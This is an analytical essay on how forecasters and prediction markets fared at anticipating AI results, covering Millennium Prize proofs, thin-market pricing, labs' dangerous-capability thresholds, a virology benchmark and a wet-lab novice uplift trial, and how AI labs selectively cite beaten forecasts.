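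Awarding the prize takes even longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the proofs had been published on the day they were announced, the institute could not consider the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028 or the Riemann proof before November 2028. In the only earlier case, Grigori Perelman posted the last parts of a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. Within three days of the Navier–Stokes announcement, the institute called that problem "apparently" settled, but in November 2026 it still listed both new results as "active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

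Traders don't always seem to take such rules into account. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed a contract for an award before 2028 at 13%. Under the two-year rule, that would have required a solution published by the end of 2025, but mathematicians had not accepted any. The contract also excludes disproofs. OpenAI's result establishes the two versions of the problem in which smooth flow breaks down, so the contract might not pay out even though the institute could award a prize for the result.

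A question's wording can also make it resolve earlier. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet, so the Navier–Stokes proof could count for 2026 if the AI's role meets the market's condition on autonomy.

### Prices without trading

A market price is only as informative as the trading behind it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 is priced at 78 cents, or 78%, on just $21 of trading. That is about 27 contracts, so the price could reflect the opinion of one person who traded for an afternoon.

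Other traders also have little reason to correct such a price. Someone who is sure that the real chance is 50% can expect to gain 28 cents on each contract they bet against, or about $7.50 on 27 contracts. That is barely enough to justify the time spent reading the rules, and the money may be tied up for years. The same 78% in a market with millions of dollars of trading would mean that many people had passed up a much larger profit.

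Two Manifold markets from July 2025 show how far a market's forecast can drift when few people trade in it. Both were about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030, and they had nearly the same rules on peer review and autonomy.

| Market | Traders | Play money traded | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* | 46 | 2,400 | 55% |
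| Manifold, yes-or-no version | 173 | 66,000 | 31% |

A trader who noticed the gap could have bought "yes" in the second market and bet against 2025–2029 in the first, but apparently nobody did so on a large enough scale to close it. The busier market is the better guide to what traders believed, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Here the less active market gave a higher probability to something that AI did in little more than a year.

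Without the trading volume, a reader can't tell whether a price reflects many trades or a single bet. But volume is an imperfect measure too. It counts past trades, some of which may be months old, and doesn't show how much money it would take to move the price today.

### Forecasts against mathematicians' ratings

A forecast for "a Millennium Prize Problem" doesn't show which of the six unsolved problems is hardest. In February 2026, Manifold had a market on which three would be the last that anyone solves, with a probability for each problem, but it had only ten traders.

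| Problem | Chance of being among the last three | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 17% | Solved |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 34% | Open |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | 46% | Partly solved |
| Riemann hypothesis | 58% | Solved |
| Hodge conjecture | 64% | Open |
| P versus NP | 67% | Open |

The probabilities should add up to 300%, since exactly three problems will be among the last three, but they add up to 286%. The ranking was still fairly accurate. The traders thought Navier–Stokes was the easiest, and it was solved first. They were wrong to think the Riemann hypothesis was harder than Yang–Mills and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

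The two solutions establish which problem was solved first in nine pairs of problems, and the market predicted seven of them correctly. A random ranking would do at least that well one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the traders knew anything. The 21 forecasters on Metaculus also expected Yang–Mills to be solved before the Riemann hypothesis, by more than seven years.

Mathematicians' attention to a problem is not a good guide either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers, then counted how many had been resolved since May 2026.

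| Rank | Problems | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 70 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 200 | 63 | 32% |

The share solved does not rise down the table, as it should if the best-known problems were the hardest for AI. Labs may have tried harder on the famous problems, which would hide some of the difference in difficulty. People had also solved problems at about the same rate at every rank, roughly 1% a year, so fame seems to be a poor measure of difficulty for both people and AI.

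The computing cost of a solution measures difficulty for AI more directly, but it can be known only after the problem is solved. Binder estimates that nine solved problems cost an average of $110 each and that Navier–Stokes cost $2.7 million, about 24,000 times as much. These estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI was in a hurry, so a slower search might have cost less.

Ratings meant to capture difficulty may measure it better than fame does. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), Thomas Bloom picked 68 problems, for their interest and difficulty, from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%) in October 2026. About a third of those results were special cases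 or otherwise incomplete. The lower rate on Bloom's list is consistent with Bloom being able to recognise hard problems, but the models and the problems were different.

Bloom, who also sits on the board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, writes in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and found out only when someone discovered a short, elegant proof. Another board member, Dan Romik, predicted that AI would produce at least one dramatic result within a year, and it did so within months. He also expected any breakthrough proofs to be fairly short and mostly to involve counterexamples or rare objects, but the Riemann proof fits neither description, and only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples.

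None of these cases has both forecasts and mathematicians' difficulty ratings for the same set of problems, so they can't show which measures difficulty better. FrontierMath: Open Problems could provide a fair test, because Epoch AI gives each model it tests four attempts per problem with the same limit on output. Forecasters and mathematicians would have to rank the problems before a new model tries them. They would also have to estimate separately the chance that each problem has a solution, because otherwise anyone who ranked an unsolvable problem as hard would seem to have judged its difficulty correctly.

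## Forecasts of dangerous-capability thresholds

AI labs have defined levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Unlike questions about benchmark scores, forecasting questions about these levels usually aren't resolved by a fixed test. The lab judges whether its own model has reached the level, and it can change the definition.

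Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated dangerous AI capabilities. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. Forecasters also expected AI to help novices in a real laboratory that summer much more than it did.

### How the labs define the levels

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Each had four levels, from low to critical. Under the definition quoted by Epoch AI, a model was "high" for CBRN if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course.

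Anthropic's policy in 2025 used numbered thresholds instead. *AI and Biological Risk* treats Anthropic's CBRN-3 as equivalent to OpenAI's High level, with both covering substantial help for novices with known weapons. CBRN-4 and OpenAI's Critical level cover helping experts develop new ones. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds concerned the automation of AI research. A model that reached a threshold could require stronger safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3.

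Words like "meaningfully" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgement. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), since October 2024 the company has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, rather than relying on tests fixed in advance. A model can therefore trigger safeguards because the company can't rule out a danger, even if nobody has shown that it exists.

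### OpenAI's risk levels in the AI Digest survey

Respondents to AI Digest's survey, whose predictions were fairly close on most of the benchmarks, also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels by the end of 2025. The questions were about a model's risk before OpenAI added safeguards.

| Area | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
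| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The three median forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Most of that error comes from the CBRN question. Epoch AI thinks some respondents expected OpenAI to under-report the risk, but that the main reason for the miss was that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Many argued, apparently correctly, that a model would struggle to develop a truly novel threat, but a model could also meet the definition by helping people with basic training.

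The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 with one that has three tracked categories instead of four. The change had nothing to do with how persuasive AI was, so the 40% forecast can't be used to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

The change may have confused forecasters on the CBRN question too. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), nine people gave a 40% chance of a "high" rating. A later Metaculus snapshot shows only 10%, although AI Digest resolved its own version of the question as yes. The new framework has a category for biological and chemical capabilities, and some forecasters may have doubted that a rating in that category would count as a CBRN rating.

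### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about what has gone wrong in complex laboratory procedures. People watch it because of what a high score might imply about biological risk.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Most participants predicted that AI would first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT after 2030.

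The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped make the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 could already match such a team. The result dates from April 2025, so the forecast date was more than five years too late. The institute says AI had crossed some of the study's thresholds within months of the survey.

The forecasters had to predict two scores, the AI's and the virologists'. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute measured the human baseline only after seeing the forecasts. Individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while o3 scored 43.8% overall. Some forecasters may have judged AI reasonably well but expected virologists to score higher than they did.

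In the same study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Taken literally, the experts' answers mean that the risk had already risen fivefold by the time the institute published them.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

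In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. There were some signs that AI helped. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.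 In a statistical model that pools all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before it came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians:

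| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast of 27% implies about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI. Only four succeeded, which is far too few to explain by chance. The forecast of how much AI would help is harder to judge, because the predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which falls within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

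The superforecasters' percentages were the most accurate, followed by those of 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists'. But the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to multiply the rate by only about 1.3. The virologists' figure matches the pooled model's estimate for the three core tasks, so they may have been wrong mainly about how well novices would do and less wrong about AI's effect. With 17 virologists and such an imprecise trial, though, the match could easily be a coincidence.

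### From a test score to a danger

The VCT and the trial cover the same field, and both involved o3, one of the models the trial's participants could use. AI had matched a top team of virologists on the VCT, but in the trial a few months later it made no significant difference to whether novices could do the work. The VCT result therefore can't by itself support a claim that novices have become dangerous.

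Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often got details wrong on one of the core tasks. Two fifths of the participants who had AI never uploaded an image to it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

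Another experiment suggests that the physical work is a large part of the difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices solved biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. They benefited much more from AI than the novices in the laboratory did, though they didn't get everything they could out of it, since AI working alone often scored higher than the novices using it.

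The trial doesn't show that AI is safe either. Models have become much better since the summer of 2025, and a trained biologist might get more from them than a novice. Compared with a real attempt, the laboratory tasks were easier because the organisers supplied the materials and simplified some steps, but harder because participants had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

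Forecasters' risk estimates barely reflected the test result. Parry and colleagues surveyed their group after o3's VCT result, and the group's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. The people and the exact question were different, but if matching the top team meant a fivefold increase in risk, a group surveyed afterwards should have given a noticeably higher number. One reasonable explanation is that a threshold looks less alarming once AI has crossed it, because an early crossing is also evidence that the test was easier, or less closely tied to danger, than people had assumed. After learning the trial's result, the group lowered its median slightly, to 0.2%.

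The trial also suggests that respondents' doubts about whether AI could help non-experts were fairly reasonable for the models of mid-2025. In explaining the CBRN forecast, Epoch AI says these doubts were wrong, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's definition. But respondents may have misjudged what OpenAI would declare more than what AI could do.

### Anthropic's levels on Metaculus

In the summer of 2025, Metaculus opened questions about when Anthropic would first report that a model had reached its higher capability thresholds. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers CBRN-4, and *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covers the two AI research thresholds.

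| Threshold | Forecasters | Expected date | Threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | 3 | 16 October 2027 | Redefined, without radiological and nuclear weapons |
| AI R&D-4 | 2 | 14 August 2027 | No direct successor |
| AI R&D-5 | 2 | 22 February 2028 | Redefined |

The dates are given to the day, but they reflect the views of only two or three people. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 18 months, the standard error of a three-person median is about a year, so three other people could easily have given a median date in 2026 or 2029.

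Metaculus scheduled its questions about Anthropic's capability thresholds to stay open until 2036 and 2041, but Anthropic no longer uses those thresholds. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now describes dangerous capabilities in words instead of numbered levels. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and six of the eight revisions changed the definitions or wording of its thresholds.

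The CBRN-4 question is the easiest to adapt. The old threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current one covers models that can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, calls this level CB-2. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty", although it has reached CB-1, the level for helping people with basic training. If Anthropic reports that a model has reached CB-2, Metaculus could reasonably accept that as the answer, though a model might meet only one of the two definitions.

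AI R&D-4 meant fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced both research thresholds with a single, much higher one. It is crossed if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The current policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce that a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, so Metaculus will probably have to annul its AI R&D-4 question unless it accepts a substitute.

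The new research threshold resembles AI R&D-5, but its meaning has already shifted. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if other obstacles halve the pace of progress and AI then doubles it, progress returns to its old pace and the threshold isn't met. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

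### When the company settles the question

A forecast that a company will report a capability depends on the company as well as on the capability:

P(report) = P(capable) × P(report if capable) + P(not capable) × P(report if not capable)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a model will have a capability by a certain date. They expect a 50% chance that the company will report the capability if the model has it, and a 20% chance that it will report it as a precaution if the model doesn't. They should forecast a 32% chance of a report. Another forecaster thinks the capability is half as likely, at 20%, but expects an 80% chance that the company will report it if it exists. If they expect the same chance of a precautionary report, they should also forecast 32%.

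A lab may report a dangerous capability as a precaution, before confirming that the model has it. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out the danger. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 in August, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *AI and Biological Risk* was written after both releases, but it lists forecasts of only a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a "high" CBRN rating that year and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system. Forecasters presumably weren't sure that applying safeguards as a precaution would count as reporting that a model was dangerous.

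Companies also have reasons to report late, since crossing a threshold can mean expensive safeguards, delays and attention from regulators. The legal stakes have also grown. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. But an early report can make a company look responsible, or its model look powerful.

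Outsiders can also disagree with a company's judgement of its own model. Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low in the September system card, and METR's tests were consistent with that. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's account of this risk for a newer model, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A question about what Anthropic reports stays open until Anthropic reports it, however strong the outside evidence.

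Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers with no financial interest in the company read its risk reports in certain cases and publish their disagreements. But they can't declare that a threshold has been crossed. A company officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and the board approves changes to it.

A better question would be about a result that AI companies don't measure themselves, so that no company could settle it by changing a definition. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what would happen if researchers repeated the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Such questions will be rare because a trial takes months and needs a laboratory.

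## How AI labs cite forecasts

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal result at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, he contrasted it with a forecast he had made in 2021. His doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had asked him to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

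This was one person's forecast about a different benchmark. Wei estimates that a top human needs about a minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. Someone who expected AI to score only 30% on MATH by 2025 would presumably have thought Olympiad gold very unlikely, but Wei didn't mention having estimated the probability.

AI had already beaten Wei's forecast three years earlier, when Minerva passed 50% on MATH. The crowd in Steinhardt's 2021 contest forecast 52% for June 2025, which was less far off than Wei's forecast. His story is good evidence that a well-informed researcher underestimated AI in 2021, but the Olympiad result added little to that evidence. There were also forecasts of Olympiad gold itself, including a 2.3% chance from superforecasters in 2022 and a 45% chance on Manifold shortly before the contest.

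### How often labs do it

Wei and his colleague Noam Brown said more about their expectations in Sequoia Capital's interview with the team. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025". About two months before the contest, Brown was willing to bet on gold. Another OpenAI researcher said he would gladly bet against it at two-to-one odds, which implies that he put the chance of gold below one third. He decided not to bet because he didn't like the idea of betting against the team.

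Manifold's traders gave gold an 82% chance in May 2025, around the time of that conversation. The colleague presumably knew more about OpenAI's models than most traders did, yet he was far more pessimistic. OpenAI could therefore have described the medal as either surprising or expected, depending on whether it cited its own staff or the market.

The table lists the clearest cases in which lab staff have described a result by recalling what people had expected.

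| Speaker and occasion | Expectation | Who held it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Olympiad announcement | 30% on MATH by July 2025 | Wei | 2021 |
| Brown, Olympiad announcement | Gold was "years away" | "Many" people | Not stated |
| Wei, interview | Gold unlikely in 2025 | Wei | First week at OpenAI |
| Brown, interview | Less than a one-in-three chance of gold | A colleague | Two months before the contest |
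| Brown, on the Navier–Stokes result | AI would solve no Millennium Prize Problem | OpenAI staff | Before the result |

Only one of the five, Wei's 30%, is a numerical forecast of a benchmark score, and none comes from Metaculus, a prediction market, a group of superforecasters or the LEAP panel. No clear case is known of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind citing a forecast from these sources to support a result in their launch posts, system cards, risk reports or papers, including those from 2026. Some may exist, since a single sentence is easy to miss in a long system card or among employees' posts on X. On this evidence, the claim that AI labs have begun citing forecasts rests on a few remarks by two people at one company, which is too little to call a practice.

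### Other uses of forecasts

Labs also use forecasts for purposes largely unrelated to benchmark difficulty. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict the effects of the release.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. Anthropic used expectations to argue that a model was not very capable in some respect, whereas Wei and Brown used them to show how impressive a model was.

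In October 2026 Anthropic published a much larger survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In it, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, surveyed in August.

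These figures are easy to misquote. The 39% is the share of people who expect such a discovery to be possible, not the probability they assign to it. If every respondent thought the chance was 60%, all of them might say they expected it. If Anthropic announces such a discovery, it could correctly say that most of the public had not expected it, but this would not show that the public had underestimated its probability tenfold, for example.

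Anthropic has also made its own forecasts. It predicted that "powerful AI", its term for extremely capable systems, could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to define the prediction more precisely and add predictions for the years before.

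Outside commentators cite forecasts more freely than the labs do. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." Yudkowsky doesn't name the forecasters. On Metaculus, the median forecast of 21 people for the same problem was December 2059. Both figures may be accurate, because the questions may differ in date or wording, but the proof came nine years before the first date and 33 years before the second.

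A commentator may also compare a result with a forecast for the wrong date. The news site gentic.news used the superforecasters' prediction for the end of 2026 to argue that Claude Mythos was improving faster than even elite forecasters had assumed. According to METR's May figure, AI had almost reached the predicted level with more than seven months to go. The argument about pace was therefore reasonable, but the model had not yet beaten the forecast.

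### The argument from surprise

When people cite a beaten forecast to show that a result is remarkable, they rely on an argument like this:

1. Forecasters expected AI to pass the test much later than it did.
2. The forecasters had a sound view of how fast AI was improving.
3. The test was as hard for AI as they thought.
4. Developers put no more effort into this particular test than the forecasters had allowed for.
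5. Therefore, AI's general ability must have jumped ahead of its previous pace.

AI passing the test earlier than forecast shows a jump in ability only if the forecasters were right about pace, difficulty and effort.

### A poor forecast

Forecasts of benchmark results have often been too low, which makes beating a forecast less impressive. In the Metaculus tournament that opened in 2020, about half of the benchmark results fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, twice the share expected if the forecasts were calibrated.

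Suppose that one benchmark result in ten reflects a real jump in ability, and that every such result lands in the top quarter. The share of top-quarter results that reflect a real jump is then

0.10 / (share of all results in the top quarter)

This is 0.10 / 0.25 = 40% with calibrated forecasts and 0.10 / 0.50 = 20% with forecasts like those in the tournament. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the tournament's bias makes a beaten forecast half as informative whatever figure is used.

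How much it means to beat a forecast also depends on who made it. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters were among the easiest groups to beat on AI progress, so "Superforecasters thought this was years away" is less impressive than their record on world events makes it sound.

Readers can check a forecast by looking at the same people's forecasts for other tests. The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance also greatly underestimated AI results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Their Olympiad forecast therefore looks like part of a general underestimate of AI, so the 2025 result that beat it is weak evidence of a jump in AI ability that year.

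### An easier test than people believed

The 2025 Olympiad was also easier for AI than it might have been. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Epoch AI considers it bad luck that the contest had no problem of intermediate difficulty, which could have shown whether the new models were better than the old ones.

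Before the contest, forecasters had to allow for all the problem sets the organisers might choose. A 45% chance of gold could reflect confidence that AI would win gold on an easy set and fail on a hard one. The set turned out to be relatively easy, so a gold medal was less surprising than the 45% suggests. Wei made a similar point in the interview, saying that the team thought it had a strong chance but knew the model would struggle more than the students on some problem sets.

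If a test is easier than people thought, several developers should pass it at about the same time. Google DeepMind announced the same score as OpenAI two days later, having solved the same five problems by a somewhat different method. The matching results are consistent with easy problems, but also with a general advance across the leading labs. They are evidence against the idea that OpenAI alone had made a large advance.

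Most benchmarks have fixed tasks, so this kind of luck doesn't affect them. But people can still misjudge how hard they are, as they did with MATH and Cybench.

### Effort aimed at the test

Developers can also reach a score early by working specifically on that test. Forecasters can underestimate or overestimate this effect, and some seem to have overestimated it for SWE-bench Verified in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed.

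OpenAI's Olympiad team had three people, and their final push lasted about two months. Wei had worked on the main technique for longer, and the team relied on the work of many others at OpenAI. Brown said they had deliberately used general methods because he and Wei had earlier spent years on systems that could play only one game. He also said OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data in the months before. Google DeepMind gave its model a set of good solutions to earlier problems, along with general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Both labs were clearly aiming at mathematics, but the effort was small compared with that behind most earlier AI systems built for a single contest.

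The Navier–Stokes proof took far more computing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports 10,000 agents and 88 hours, or up to 880,000 hours of work. One person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to work that long. To forecast the date well, people would have had to predict both that a lab would make an attempt on this scale and how capable its model would be.

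A proof of a famous theorem is equally valuable whether it cost $100 or several million, but a benchmark score matters mainly as a sign of what a model can do on other tasks. The best check is therefore to give the model a similar test that its developers did not work on. If it does well there too, effort aimed at the original test is not the main explanation for its score.

Much of the surprise at the Olympiad result, then, has an ordinary explanation. The remaining surprise is that a general-purpose language model won gold by writing proofs in plain English within the students' time limit, as Brown stressed when announcing the result. But the best-known forecasts, including the one in Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, were about whether any AI would win gold, even a specialised theorem prover, so they can't show how surprising it was that a general-purpose language model did.

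### Which forecasts get quoted

Labs have a reason to quote forecasts that they beat and no reason to quote those that they missed. Even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there will nearly always be something to quote. Suppose that 20 independent forecasts cover a new model's results, and each has a 10% chance of being far too low. The chance that at least one of them is far too low is

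1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A reader who sees only that forecast would think the model had greatly surprised everyone, even though the 20 forecasts together were exactly as accurate as they should have been. In practice, forecast errors are correlated, so a launch may have several such forecasts or none.

Forecasts that AI failed to beat get little attention, and labs would be unlikely to cite them in launch posts. Metaculus forecasters at one point gave a 14% chance that AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2026. The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was about seven points lower.

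The same applies to lab leaders' predictions. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions. Only one had come true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of the leaders' accuracy. Todd, who looked at a wider range of forecasts, found them only slightly too optimistic.

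Lab staff sometimes make forecasts that later results beat. In the interview about the Olympiad, the host asked whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize Problems a year later, and Wei replied that those were "still very far away". He said that an Olympiad problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, that research mathematics might take the same person 1,500 hours, and that people in whole fields had spent their lifetimes on the Millennium problems. OpenAI solved one of them about 14 months after the medal. Quoting Wei's answer now would make the proof look astonishing, but quoting Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics would make it look almost expected.

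Quoting forecasts selectively can exaggerate a surprise, but public forecasts recorded beforehand also make it harder to deny that a result was surprising. Without them, people tend to remember having expected whatever happened. After OpenAI announced its medal, one online commenter wrote that the result was "obviously going to happen". Another pointed out that the Manifold market had stood at about 40% just before. The first commenter then accepted that many people had not expected gold so soon.

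A written forecast can also establish in advance which results would be surprising. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* appeared before the contest and distinguished results that might generate hype from results that would show something new. When Epoch AI later played down the gold medals, readers could check that it had set its standard before the contest.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis. People had named it as a warning sign long before, so nobody could say that Anthropic had chosen it after seeing what its model could do. When AI solved other famous problems, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether those problems happened to be easy for it. Labs could prevent similar doubts about their choice of forecasts. Before testing a new model, a lab could publish a list of the forecasts it will compare the results with, and then report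 on all of them.

### What a sound citation includes

A lab that wanted to cite a forecast for the 94% that AI reached on FrontierMath could write something like this:

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 339 AI experts, not all of whom answered, to forecast the highest AI score on FrontierMath's original problems. The median forecast was 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. At least three quarters of the forecasts for 2030 were 90% or lower. AI reached 94% by September 2026, after Epoch AI had corrected errors in the benchmark. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2025 was also too low, at 31% compared with an actual score of 40.7%.

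This gives readers what they need to judge the comparison.

Small differences in the wording of a forecast question can decide whether AI beat the forecast. In the comments on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one person gave a 30–35% chance of gold by an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. Google DeepMind's medal would not count under that condition, because the company supplied its model with solutions to earlier problems, but anyone who quoted only the percentage would think it did. Published wording can also be wrong. A lab that had quoted LEAP's 23% for rapid progress from the original report, or from the first version of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, would have repeated the institute's wording mistake. A summary can also leave out forecasters' reservations, as Good Judgment complained about ForecastBench, so it helps to read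 the full report.

The date of a cited forecast matters because forecasts change until a question closes, and the last one is often the least informative. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on 27 February 2025 and resolved as yes on 8 August. The page shows a final probability of 99.9%, mostly because OpenAI had already announced the model by then. To show what people had expected, a citation would need a figure from the spring. Conversely, a very old forecast may predate years of progress that everyone already knows about, as Wei's did.

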